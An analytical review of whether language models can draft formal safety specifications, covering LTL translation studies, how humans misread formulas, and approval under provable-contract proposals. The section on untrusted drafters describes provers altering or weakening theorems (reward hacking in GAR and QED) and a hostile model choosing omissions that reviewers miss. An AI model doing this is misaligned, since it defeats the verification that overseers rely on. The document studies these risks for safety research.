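The framework paper also cites research by Seshia and others on learning specifications from data. For instance, a program could read the records of 200 alarms and propose the shortest deadline that the valves always met. If the slowest closure took 4.1 seconds, the rule would be "within 4.1 seconds", but if one sticky valve took 40 seconds, it would be "within 40 seconds". An engineer can read either rule at a glance, which is an advantage over a neural network trained to recognise safe behaviour. But the program bases the deadline only on past closures, so somebody still has to know how fast the valves need to close.

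### Atlas Computing and Dougherty: conventional tools and narrower rules

Atlas Computing wants formal verification to spread through critical infrastructure. It writes in a summary of its work that the method has been too expensive for all but the simplest or most critical subsystems, and that AI could make it widespread within years instead of decades. Many more people would then have to write specifications, most of them with little training in logic.

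The organisation's launch post, *Announcing Atlas Computing*, proposes giving users tools to create specifications and to interrogate them "with non-learned tools" (software that doesn't use machine learning). The specifications would list at least the baseline safety requirements. A separate system would then generate candidate solutions and evidence that they meet the specification.

A model checker is one such tool. It searches a system's possible behaviours by fixed rules and, if it finds one that breaks a given property, shows it as an example. An engineer could use it to check whether the weak valve formula ever allows a delay of more than five seconds, and it would produce a run in which the valve closes after six. Unlike a language model that translates the formula back into English, it has no information about what the engineer wanted, which is an advantage here.

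Atlas Computing wants AI to help write specifications. The abstract of a May 2024 talk, *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis*, describes a roadmap Atlas was developing with Topos and promises demonstrations of what language models could already do "out of the box". So its restriction applies to examining specifications, not writing them. Reviewers using non-learned tools would not depend on AI agents, as they could under ARIA's 2026 thesis, but they would get answers only to the questions they ask.

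Quinn Dougherty, a co-author of the vericoding benchmark, reduces the amount that needs specifying. In *July 2024 welcome edition*, Dougherty (2024) recalls that he started the newsletter "Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI" after a few years of telling people that formal verification was not what they were looking for. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) reports a benchmark result in which the best model wrote sound and complete specifications for only 51 percent of tasks. He has since renamed the newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*, and describes keeping AI "in a box" with formal verification there as his "whole thing".

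A box needs a much simpler specification than a ban on harm does. It might list the files an AI system can read and the network addresses it can contact, and forbid everything else:

Sends(x, address) → address ∈ PermittedList

A person could write or check this rule in a few minutes, so there is little reason to delegate it to a model. But the rule covers only where messages go, not what they contain. If the grid's control computer is on the list, the AI system can follow the rule and still send that computer a command that electrocutes a repair worker.

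## How often do models draft the wrong specification, and do people notice?

Level 5 of the framework paper's scale and ARIA's patch reviews both depend on somebody noticing a wrong specification before the system runs. Researchers have measured how often language models draft wrong specifications and how often reviewers miss them, though mostly in separate experiments and on short formulas.

### Drafts that parse and drafts that are right

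Much of this research uses linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for how a system behaves over time. Here is a rule that a valve must close after every alarm:

G(Alarm → F Closed)

G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "now or at some later moment". If a model leaves out a bracket, software rejects the draft at once. A draft without the G still parses, but it covers only an alarm at the first moment. A verifier could then prove that a plant satisfies the draft even if its valve jams in every later alarm.

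*LTLGuard* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B, a small model, produced valid LTL 10.0 percent of the time on its own and the right formula 7.1 percent of the time. With relevant worked examples and software that restricted output to the grammar of LTL, 92.8 percent of its formulas parsed and 38.5 percent were right. Although far more formulas were right overall, the share of parsed formulas that were right fell from about seven in ten to about four in ten, so successful parsing became weaker evidence that a formula was right.

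Larger models do much better. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 requirements from seven software requirements documents and had six models translate each one five times. They judged all 450 formulas by hand. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 63 percent for GPT 5-mini to 83 percent for GPT 5.2. Four of the models reached 93 percent when one correct formula in five attempts counted as success. But someone then has to pick out the correct formula, and Newcomb and Ochoa note that this person would probably need to know some temporal logic.

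The averages hide large differences between requirements. The models translated two of the 15 correctly every time, but only 17 percent of their attempts at another were right. That requirement permits a manual override except during EMCON and HERO, two military conditions. GPT 5-mini produced a formula equivalent to this one, where X means "at the next moment":

G((Automatic ∧ ¬EMCON ∧ ¬HERO) → X OverridePermitted)

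A system that always permits overrides would satisfy the formula, even though the formula looks like a faithful translation. It requires the system to permit an override when neither condition holds, but it doesn't forbid one when either condition does.

Under another requirement, only the person who started a call can talk, and everybody else listens. The models got this right in 27 percent of attempts. The wrong formulas often covered the talker or the listeners but not both. Newcomb and Ochoa conclude that the models struggled most with permission, exclusion and differences between roles, all of which are common in safety rules. The models had no trouble with a longer requirement about retrying a failed connection, though the researchers had rated it harder than the override rule.

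Accuracy can look higher on standard benchmarks. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports accuracies of 94.5 to 96.7 percent for its translation system on academic test sets, where the formulas are short, regular and full of abstract placeholders. With a placeholder, the model doesn't have to decide what a word means. In the grid example, a formula about "p" can be correct even if "p" stands for a definition of "person" that omits maintenance crews.

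### Contracts for faulty programs

A model that drafts a software specification can often see the program as well as the requirement. Seeing the program may help, but it may also lead the model to describe what the program does instead of what it should do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this with 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers.

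Each model received the contest problem and one program, with no hint about whether the program was right. It had to write a contract, which states what the program may assume about its input and must guarantee about its output, along with intermediate statements to help the verifier. A contract that matches the requirement should make the proof of a faulty program fail. The table covers the 903 faulty programs.

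| Model | Contract parses | Matches the requirement | Proof fails, but the contract is wrong | Proof accepts the faulty program | Unclassified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 235 (26%) | 156 | 33 | 303 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 222 (25%) | 103 | 83 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 219 (24%) | 109 | 69 | 116 |

GPT-5.5 wrote many more contracts that parsed than the other two models, but hardly any more that counted as right.

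The automatic grading was rough and erred in both directions. It could count a contract as right even if the contract accepted more than half of the wrong outputs in the tests. But when people reviewed 50 of GPT-5.5's contracts by hand, they judged 15 to be right, while the software counted only 7, largely because it couldn't classify many of the complicated ones. Wang and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning. Newer models, or the same ones with extended reasoning on, may well do better.

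The most worrying contracts are the 185 that let a faulty program through. Of these, 74 were too weak to expose the bug, and the other 111 matched the program's buggy behavior. A verifier then correctly proves that the program meets its contract, even though the program is faulty.

For example, one problem describes a diamond-shaped figure that starts as one cell and gains a border of new cells at each step, and asks how many cells it has after n steps. The program correctly returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote a contract requiring the result to equal 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the verifier proved it immediately. When GPT-5.5 was also given the problem, it defined the count step by step, as the problem does, and the verifier couldn't prove that the program's formula matched this definition. A contract copied from the code would have been just as easy to prove if the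 formula had been wrong.

On the 500 correct programs, 23 percent of contracts passed verification when the models saw only the code, and 18 percent passed when they also saw the requirement. A team that selected drafts by whether they passed verification would therefore tend to favour those that copy the code. This is a serious problem for the framework paper's plan to have AI infer specifications from old software.

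Revision helped a little. Wang and colleagues had each model work out what the requirement demands before writing the contract, then revise it for up to three rounds using the verifier's output. Another model call judged when to stop. The share of contracts that matched the requirement rose from 25 to 29 percent overall. For GPT-5.5, the share peaked after the first revision and then fell. Wang and colleagues suspect that further repair can make a contract fit the faulty program more closely.

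### Why intent has no automatic oracle

All of these researchers could grade the drafts because the right answers were already known. Newcomb and Ochoa wrote their own formulas first, and Wang and colleagues had test cases from the contests. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) uses a program that checks whether a draft and a reference formula allow exactly the same behaviours. This is an excellent test, but a team that needs a draft won't have a reference formula to compare it with.

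In software testing, an oracle is whatever supplies the right answer. Lahiri of Microsoft Research argues in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", and gives the request "remove duplicates" as an example. From the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one person wants 1, 2, 3, 4 and another wants 1, 3, 4, with every number that repeats removed. Both readings are reasonable, and no program can work out from the words alone which one a person meant.

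A program can compare a formula with examples that the user has accepted. Lahiri describes two measures. A specification is sound, relative to a set of examples, if it accepts all of them. It is complete to the extent that it rejects altered versions of those examples with wrong results.

The valve formula with the missing five-second deadline passes the soundness test but fails the completeness test. It correctly accepts an example in which the alarm sounds at noon and the valve closes four seconds later, but it still accepts the example when the closing time is changed to one o'clock. The tests reveal the missing deadline without anyone having to read the formula, though a person did have to say that four seconds is acceptable and an hour is not.

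These tests can catch errors that expert readers miss. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for a program that returns the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, a flaw similar to that of the sorting specification in the vericoding benchmark. Across the full set, the automatic tests found three wrong labels and two specifications with copy-and-paste inconsistencies, all of which the human labellers had missed.

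But both measures depend on the examples. If no example includes a repair worker, a formula that ignores repair workers can score perfectly on both. The altered results must also resemble mistakes a system might really make, which Lahiri considers the harder part.

A partial specification can still be useful for finding bugs. Lahiri reports that output checks written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection from Java projects. In bug finding, a missing check lets through only the bugs it would have caught. A gap is more serious in a safety guarantee, because the system may do anything the specification does not forbid.

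### How well people read formulas

If the user is the only oracle, they have to understand what the formula allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this understanding with 62 people and a game of capture the flag on a grid. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can also express time limits and numerical values. Each participant saw a starting position and a specification for the blue team's plans, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would meet it and still lose, or no plan could meet it.

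Checking whether every plan that meets a specification would win is close to a safety reviewer's job. For instance, a specification might require a blue robot to reach the flag and return home, but not to stay away from a red robot. Some plans that meet it would win and others would lose, so the right answer is that the specification is invalid.

Participants gave the right answer 45 percent of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 percent. Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but usually misjudged those that allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous mistake. The researchers suggest that some participants stopped checking once they found one winning plan.

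Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28, and scores varied widely even among the 13 who knew the field well. Those 13 were very confident, and about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. A manager therefore could not have used their confidence to decide which of their approvals to question.

The researchers also tried three ways of showing each specification: the raw formula, an English version with indented lines, and a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the researchers found no significant effect of format on accuracy. This should worry anyone who expects a friendlier display to solve the problem, including the designers of ARIA's review tools. Other kinds of presentation might still help, since all three formats displayed the same rule and none showed what it would allow.

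In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) gave students and researchers simpler tasks over two years, asking them to translate short LTL formulas into English and English sentences into LTL. They began the study after two of them attended a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience caught it.

| Participants | Wrong when reading LTL | Wrong when writing LTL |
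| --- | --- | --- |
| 57 students of applied logic (2021) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL (2021) | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students of applied logic (2022) | 24% | 47% |

Reading the formulas was easier than writing them, which gives some support to having models write specifications and people review them. But these formulas were much shorter than any realistic safety specification, and even the researchers misread about one in seven.

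One common misconception was about "until". The formula PumpOff U Closed means that the pump stays off until the valve closes, and that the valve does eventually close. Half of the students in 2021 and 9 of the 11 in 2022 made reading mistakes that suggested they didn't know about the second condition. Someone with this misconception would think the formula lets the valve stay open forever.

The most common writing mistake was to leave out G, as in the valve rule that covered only the first moment. When reading, people more often made the opposite mistake and added an operator that wasn't there. A reviewer can therefore miss a drafter's omission. If a drafter writes Alarm → F Closed and means "always", the reviewer may read "always" into it too, but the formula still covers only the first moment. Models also leave out temporal operators, and Newcomb and Ochoa counted 18 such omissions.

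Siu and colleagues also review earlier experiments with the specification language Z, which had similar results. Trained computer scientists sometimes fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a formula referred to familiar real-world things. For example, a reviewer who knows that valves close quickly may not notice that a formula sets no deadline for closing them. In another Z study, students on a specification course recognised symbols correctly 89 percent of the time, but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63 percent of the time. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training.

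Most of these experiments used specifications that people had written. *SpecSyn* (2026) is closer to the proposals, because its 17 participants rated specifications from an LLM-based tool, also called SpecSyn, and from competing methods. They thought the tool's specifications captured what the programs were meant to do, and largely agreed with one another. However, ratings measure how convincing a specification is, and a subtly wrong one may be very convincing. The expert labels in Lahiri's example are more informative, because somebody later checked them.

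There is also some evidence that models can't simply take over the reviewing. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) tested whether language models could detect errors in model-written specifications for interactive tools. It concluded that people should find the errors and models should repair them.

### Asking people about cases

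People seem to do better when they judge a concrete case. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs for a request, looks for inputs for which their outputs differ, and shows the user one possible result at a time. For the common-elements task, it might ask whether the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers no has specified that the result shouldn't contain repeats, without reading any formal text.

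In a small controlled study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that participants judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent with TiCoder. The study covered short programs, not safety specifications, but a user's answer about what a program should output can also expose a bad specification. For example, once a user has confirmed that [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3], a computer can change the result to an empty list and check whether the specification still accepts it. The specification GPT-4 wrote does accept it, so that one answer would have exposed a flaw that expert reviewers missed.

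Specialists benefit from examples too. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) presents formulas for dangerous traffic situations, written by researchers with backgrounds in logic. They report that a tool that generates example behaviours helped them refine their drafts. This was not a controlled test, but it fits the other results.

A reviewer learns more from a disaster that the formula permits than from a simulation in which the grid controller behaves well. The good simulation encourages the habit that Siu and colleagues suspected in their participants, who may have stopped after finding one good plan. Siu and colleagues also suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, because asking whether a single one is valid encourages them to say yes. One way to do this is to have them compare drafts A and B on the swap between Ann and Bob.

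Like any comparison of drafts, though, TiCoder can't reveal an omission that all the candidates share.

### Mistakes in specifications that people wrote

Errors in machine-written drafts are a weaker argument against machine drafting if people make just as many. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep copies of data on several servers. Experts had written machine-checked proofs for all three. The team spent more than eight months looking for bugs and found 16.

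| Where the bugs were | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disks and operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| The verified protocols themselves | 0 |

The last row is impressive because the protocols are notoriously hard to implement and mature unverified systems contain many protocol bugs. The proofs worked as intended, and the mistakes were in their assumptions.

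One of the two specification bugs was in a system called IronFleet. Suppose a client sends a request to add £10 to an account, gets no reply and sends it again. The server should add the money only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove the protection, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and didn't understand the property they were proving to include this requirement, so the experts disagreed partly about what the specification was supposed to mean.

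The other mistake was in a test program for a system called Chapar. A user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded", and anyone who sees the post should be able to see the photo. The program should have checked that the photo was there. Instead, after finding that the post said "Uploaded", it checked that the post wasn't empty, so the check could never fail.

Many of the other bugs came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. Chapar's servers, for example, assumed a reliable network but exchanged updates using a method that can lose or duplicate messages. In guaranteed-safe AI, that would be an error in the world model, so an audit of only the specification would miss it.

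These figures don't give an error rate comparable to the models' scores, because Fonseca and colleagues counted bugs in three finished research systems whose developers had worked on them at length, whereas Newcomb and Ochoa graded first drafts. Greenman and colleagues offer a better comparison. In their study, researchers got 28 percent of written formulas wrong and students got 47 percent wrong. GPT 5.2 got 17 percent wrong, but its requirements were different and often longer, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it gives little reason to think that a person working alone, without tools, would write fewer wrong formulas than a good model.

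To check specifications without relying on careful reading, Fonseca and colleagues also recommend negative testing, in which engineers deliberately put a bug into a program and confirm that verification then fails. IronFleet's specification fails this test, because the program still verifies without its protection against repeated requests. Engineers could test a grid controller's specification by adding a command to the controller that electrocutes a repair worker. If the proof still succeeds, the specification has a gap. The researchers' toolkit could detect the IronFleet gap and 12 of the other bugs, but not the useless check in Chapar's test program.

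### What "human audited" is worth

If a model drafts 100 separate rules and gets 17 wrong, as GPT 5.2's first-attempt rate would suggest, the number of errors left after review depends on how many the reviewer misses. The miss rates used here are hypothetical.

| Share of wrong rules each reviewer misses | Wrong rules left after one review | After two independent reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.7 | 0.17 |
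| 50% | 8.5 | 4.25 |

Two reviewers who share a misconception aren't independent, and Greenman and colleagues found misconceptions shared by half a class or more, so the second column of results is optimistic. Even if reviewers were fully independent and each missed 10 percent of the wrong rules, it would take six reviews to bring the expected number of wrong rules below 0.0001, the limit Draft B sets on the chance of harm. Not every wrong rule would hurt somebody, but such a precise limit can easily make the whole arrangement seem safer than it is.

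Level 5's rank depends on a successful audit, and the evidence doesn't support assuming that the audit will succeed. "Human audited" describes a procedure, so the label could apply whether the reviewer catches nearly every error or approves whatever looks familiar. I'd treat it as weak evidence unless the reviewers had done well on a test with planted errors.

It is much less clear how the numbers change for large specifications. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity, but their specifications contained only 17 to 49 symbols. Wang and colleagues found that contracts were much harder to verify for longer and more complex programs. When the models saw only the code of a correct program, about 61 percent of their contracts passed verification if the program had no loops, compared with 5 percent if it had nested loops. Verification rates depend on proof difficulty as well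 as drafting, so this drop doesn't show that the contracts were less faithful. On the faulty programs, about 38 percent of GPT-5.5's contracts matched the requirement for the simplest programs, compared with 23 percent for those with nested loops.

Longer specifications are probably harder to review in ways that these experiments couldn't show. Someone reading page 900 of the formal safety manual that Omohundro imagines might need to remember a definition from page 40, and would find it harder to spot faults in how the parts combine, like the one in draft B.

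The participants in these studies had no tools or colleagues and little at stake, unlike real reviewers. A power company could spend months on one specification, run simulations and negative tests, and bring in people who know both the grid and the logic. A larger specification also contains more statements that depend on one another, so reviewers may find an error when two of them contradict each other. The 45 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how a professional team would perform.

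The tendency to approve wrong specifications is more likely to carry over. Participants in the experiments with Z also approved them readily, and Siu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they reanalysed Greenman's data. People did worst at catching specifications that look acceptable but aren't, which is the purpose of a safety review. All of these studies involve honest mistakes, whereas a model trying to weaken a specification could pick the kind that reviewers tend to miss.

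Human auditing can be a strong safeguard when a specification is easy to check, such as a list of permitted network addresses or the three conditions in Signal's arithmetic routine. But an audit of a formula that defines harm to everyone a power grid might affect would need to include cases, negative tests and planted errors before its approval meant much.

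## Can an untrusted model draft specifications as safely as it can search for proofs?

Tegmark and Omohundro would accept a safety proof even from a hostile AI, because people can validate it "independent of the alignment status" of whatever wrote it. ARIA relies on the same idea. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann leaves the hard search to AI while "the checker stays small and trusted". If this reasoning also applied to specifications, it would matter much less that people are poor at reviewing formulas.

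### Why nobody has to trust the prover

The argument has five premises:

1. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one.
2. The checker is simple enough for people to trust.
3. The prover can't change the statement it has to prove.
4. Any proof that passes is as good as any other.
5. If no proof passes, the AI system doesn't run.

Most proofs today are easy to check, but larger ones could be a problem. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to handle proofs several orders of magnitude larger than existing ones, with many checks running in parallel. A fast parallel checker will probably need more code than a simple one, which leaves more room for bugs. A team could guard against those bugs by also running the finished proof through a slow, simple checker.

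*Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) explains that a small proof checker is appealing because people only have to trust one small program, once. But even a small checker needs some maintenance. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites a case in which a trained prover exploited a flaw in the proof assistant's software. Developers can fix a flaw like that once they find it.

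A hostile prover gains nothing by choosing one valid proof over another. It may gain a lot if it also writes the program, because many programs can meet the same specification and it could pick the most harmful one. The prover's motives therefore stop mattering only if the specification rules out every harmful program, and a bad drafter can write a specification that doesn't.

A failed proof search is also safe. If the model makes mistakes, stops too early or withholds a proof, people lose time and perhaps a useful system, but nothing dangerous goes into service.

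### Where the argument stops

Suppose a model drafts a formula for "Do not make things worse than doing nothing." To check whether the formula captures what people meant, a program would need a formal version of their intention to compare it with. But anyone who had that version could use it as the specification, and if a model had written it, somebody would have to check it too.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) accept in *SWE-Proof* that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches an informal intention. Their benchmark attaches machine-checked solutions to 500 real software problems.

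Automated tools can check the narrower question of whether a specification and a program agree. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) tests both whether the program meets the specification and whether the specification allows only the program's results. For example, a program might return the larger of two numbers, a and b, while its specification requires only that the result be at least a. The program passes the first test, but the specification fails the second because a program that returned a + 1 would also meet it. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a related test of whether a specification requires two calls with the same input to return the same result.

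These tests are good at finding loose specifications, but they don't check a specification against the user's intention. A program that always returns `a`, with a specification requiring exactly `a`, would pass both, whatever the user wanted. The tests also work poorly for safety rules, because a ban on harm should leave a controller free to act in many ways.

An untrusted model can still be useful for finding faults in a draft specification, because people can check any case it finds. But no single case can show that the draft is right. If the model reports nothing, it may have searched badly or withheld what it found, and the draft may then go into use with its fault. This is more dangerous than a failed search for a proof, which keeps the system off.

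### What models do when they can change the question

Some provers have changed the statements they were supposed to prove. *GAR* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained a prover on 1,024 theorems per step, with 16 attempts at each. Without a penalty for changes, the share of theorems that the prover altered in at least one attempt rose from 43 percent at the start to 74 percent by the fourth step. With a penalty, it stayed below 40 percent.

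A theorem counts as altered if even one of 16 attempts changed it, so the rate per attempt could be much lower. The researchers also trace the alterations to self-correction. Models that learn to fix mistakes in their reasoning may also "fix" the theorem, and a strict ban could suppress a useful skill. But the prover was simplifying statements, and it did so more often as training continued, so the team calls this reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task).

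*QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open mathematical problems, reports similar behaviour but gives no rate. Models sometimes strengthened an assumption, weakened the conclusion or proved a special case, and presented the result as a proof of the original problem.

Those models were meant to leave the statement unchanged. Zeng and colleagues instead asked models to write both the program and the specification for new programming problems. Even with four attempts, the best model, GPT-5, produced a matching pair for only 2.65 percent of problems, and many of those pairs solved a simpler task than the user requested.

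Ma, Mikek and colleagues tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on all 500 of their software problems. The model received a problem report and the existing code, and had to write a specification and a program that verified against it. Three AI auditors then looked for faults. On average across three verification tools, 56 percent of the specifications passed.

| Fault in the specification | Average share |
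| --- | --- |
| Leaves out some of the required behaviour | 42.5% |
| Rules out correct behaviour | 13.1% |
| Accepts a wrong program for a part it covers | 3.9% |
| Excludes inputs that the program should handle | 3.1% |
| Makes a bad assumption about existing code | 1.9% |

The model rarely excluded difficult inputs or added bad assumptions, two of the most obvious ways to make a proof easier. Leaving out required behaviour also makes a proof easier, but a drafter who had missed part of the problem would do the same. The experiment had no comparison group that wrote specifications without needing a proof, so it can't show whether the model left out behaviour to make the proof easier or by mistake. The auditors were also language models, so their verdicts aren't conclusive.

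Other results suggest honest error. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a task in which paired numbers must have no common factor greater than 1. One model's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it wrongly accepted 3 and 6. On another task, a model wrote a specification that rejected correct answers, which would be an odd mistake if the model were trying to make the proof easy.

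In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked models to complete specifications for 303 C functions so that the functions would verify. Only 31.4 percent did, but the models preserved the intended behaviour in about 92 percent of the conditions on what a function may assume and must deliver, so when verification failed, they had usually not changed what was to be proved.

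None of these researchers reports a model distorting a specification to serve its own goals. But an accidental omission and a deliberate one can result in the same formula, so a reviewer couldn't tell them apart by reading it.

### Which safeguard addresses which failure

A drafter makes an honest error when it tries to capture the intention and fails. It makes a shared error when whoever checks its work has the same blind spot. In deliberate distortion, the drafter chooses a wrong formula because of what that formula permits.

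| Safeguard | Honest error | Shared error | Deliberate distortion | What the reviewer must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People write the specification | Swaps the model's errors for people's | No help | Stops the model, but not a corrupt author | Understand the formal language |
| Limit on the drafting model's ability | May add errors | No help | Makes distortion less subtle | Keep up with the model |
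| Criticism by a second model | Helps | Helps if the critic has different blind spots | Helps if the critic is honest | Judge objections, and not treat silence as approval |
| Examples that separate drafts | Helps | No help if every draft has the gap | Helps if the drafter doesn't choose the examples | Know what should happen in each case |
| Short specifications | Helps | Little help | Leaves less room to hide | Read every definition and notice what is missing |

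Human authors know what they meant, so they don't have to reconstruct a model's reasoning. But they still make mistakes. Zeng and colleagues count 14 faulty examples among 50 that experts wrote. ARIA's original human-level limit has a different drawback, because a weaker model may be more likely to misread the rule.

A second model works best when it has a narrow job and produces something people can check. The QED researchers found that a single reviewing agent missed critical problems when it had to check everything at once. *SpecAgent* warns that models judge the strength of specifications inconsistently.

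Ma, Mikek and colleagues turn much of this criticism into tests. Their auditors write correct and faulty programs, and the verifier must accept the correct ones and reject the faulty ones. It must also reject the original bug and most programs with one small change. These tests rely on a known correct solution, though, and a grid operator has no perfect controller to use as a reference.

Concrete tests can expose a weak specification after a proof has succeeded. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) covers 110 programs, some of which verified against specifications that tests then showed were too weak. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected another four faulty specifications after seeing the results of tests that should fail. But a model that writes both the specification and the tests can leave the same case out of both.

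Short specifications are easier to read, but real software may need longer ones. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median specification length of 16 lines for a benchmark of mostly textbook programs and 117 lines for SWE-Proof. A length limit could also encourage Claude to leave out required behaviour, which is already the most common fault in its specifications, because omissions make a specification shorter.

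### Does it help to separate the drafter from the prover?

*Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system for research mathematics in which one agent writes the formal theorem and another proves it. The main theorem must pass review before the proof begins, so the prover can't choose an easier one. But the drafting agent does the review itself and may miss its own mistakes.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues use a fixed specification when they train models to write verified programs. Software compares the specification in each submission with the original, though this can't show whether the original was correct. A program that verifies only because its specification was changed scores lower than a partial proof that keeps the original. Under this system, the success rate on unseen programs from one benchmark rose from 66.1 to 93.5 percent, so protecting the specification didn't prevent the model from learning.

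Separation removes the drafter's incentive only if its reward doesn't depend on the proof. In GAR, one model invents problems and another solves them, but the inventor's reward is:

(1 − p)(1 − m) if p > 0, and 0 if p = 0

Here p is the share of proofs that pass, and m is the share in which the prover altered the statement. If the prover never alters the statement, a problem it solves once in 16 attempts earns about 0.94, while one it never solves earns nothing. This reward makes sense for practice problems, where nobody has a particular theorem in mind. A model drafting safety specifications under the same reward would learn to avoid requirements that the prover can't prove, including those that the controller violates.

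People can create the same pressure without any training by sending a specification back whenever its proof fails. Ma, Mikek and colleagues do this with assumptions about existing code. A model revises any assumption that is too weak for the proof, but it must also revise any assumption that the real code violates, a test that has no equivalent for safety requirements.

Developers could instead reward a drafter for matching people's judgments on cases it hasn't seen. That would remove the incentive to make proofs easy, but it wouldn't remove a goal the model already had. If copies of one model served as drafter and critic, they might share that goal.

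### The case for using models anyway

Models can find cases that people forget. When Claude Opus 4.8 fixed software problems without a formal specification, 85.0 percent of its fixes passed the projects' hidden tests. Ma, Mikek and colleagues then had AI auditors look for new tests that Claude's fix would fail and the known correct fix would pass. Only 58.2 percent of the fixes survived. Anyone can check the auditors' tests by rerunning them, without having to trust the auditor that wrote them.

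Models can also write useful specifications when they have something reliable to work from. Claude's success rate didn't improve when it wrote its own specifications, but it rose to about 95 percent when Claude was given the benchmark's. Models had written the benchmark's specifications too, with access to the correct fix and repeated checks against it. This is good evidence for using models to draft specifications where a trusted reference exists, such as when engineers translate a working program into another language.

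Partial specifications are also useful. A proof that a controller never overloads a transmission line is worth having even if it doesn't cover repair workers, as long as nobody treats it as a proof of overall safety. Most of Claude's specifications were sound for the parts they covered, and their main weakness was how much they left out.

If a model leaves an address off a list of permitted network addresses, that address is only blocked, as with the list of permitted DNA sequences. If the model adds a dangerous address, a reviewer who knows what the addresses lead to can find it by reading the list. With a list of forbidden addresses, the model could allow a dangerous address by leaving it out, and the reviewer would have no entry to check.

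## Who has the authority to approve a specification?

Expert reviewers check whether a formula expresses what people meant. Approval is the decision to accept it, made by the people who would bear the risk or somebody entitled to act for them. Either step can fail even if the other succeeds. Experts might confirm that a formula matches a rule exactly, although the company that wrote the rule had no right to set it. Or a parliament might vote for a limit on harm that protects maintenance crews, and an engineer might then leave the crews out of the formula, in which case parliament's approval doesn't cover it.

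In practice, formalising a rule overlaps with approving it. Formalising raises questions that nobody voted on, such as whether a bruise counts as harm. An expert who settles such a question alone has made part of the approval decision.

### Drug approval without the regulator

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan to drug regulation. Before a company can sell a new drug, it has to convince government-appointed experts, such as those at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that the drug meets safety standards. The developer of a potentially harmful AI system would likewise have to prove that the system meets standards "agreed upon by society". The law would require providers of powerful hardware to enforce this requirement automatically. Tegmark and Omohundro expect this to push AI companies to invest in safety, much as the FDA's existence pushes drug companies to pay for clinical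 trials.

The analogy with drug regulation works well for the burden of proof, which falls on the seller in both cases, but less well for approval. Drug regulators judge one drug at a time using its trial results, and they can ask for another trial if something looks odd. Under the AI plan, people make all their judgments before any particular system is submitted, and a chip then checks proofs against the standard. If the standard overlooks maintenance crews, a controller that electrocutes them could be approved because no official reviews it individually.

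One advantage of replacing the official with a chip is that nobody can lobby or blackmail it. Tegmark and Omohundro worry about regulatory capture, in which a company gains control of its regulators. They warn that technical safety work won't be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government. Automatic enforcement protects proof checking from capture, but a company could still influence whoever writes the standard.

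It is also unclear whose agreement counts. Elsewhere in the paper, Tegmark and Omohundro call for a "global industry standard" with specifications proportionate to the risk. An industry could agree on one without asking anyone outside it, and no existing body can approve a safety standard for the whole world.

### Rules for changing the rules

In Tegmark and Omohundro's terms, a provable contract is secure hardware that checks a planned action against a formal specification before allowing it. A provable meta-contract controls how people create and change other contracts. It might set a voting procedure for updates or require every contract to comply with local laws. The highest-level meta-contracts might encode basic human values that all contracts must satisfy.

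Here is a constructed voting rule for changing a contract c:

Changed(c) → at least 67 of the 100 registered members signed the change

Hardware can enforce this rule fairly easily, because software can check digital signatures. The rule also makes bribery harder, since an attacker must bribe 67 people instead of one. But the hardware can't check whether those 67 understood the change, or whether the right 100 people are on the register. Anyone who controls the register could add friendly members, so the meta-contract also needs a rule for changing the register.

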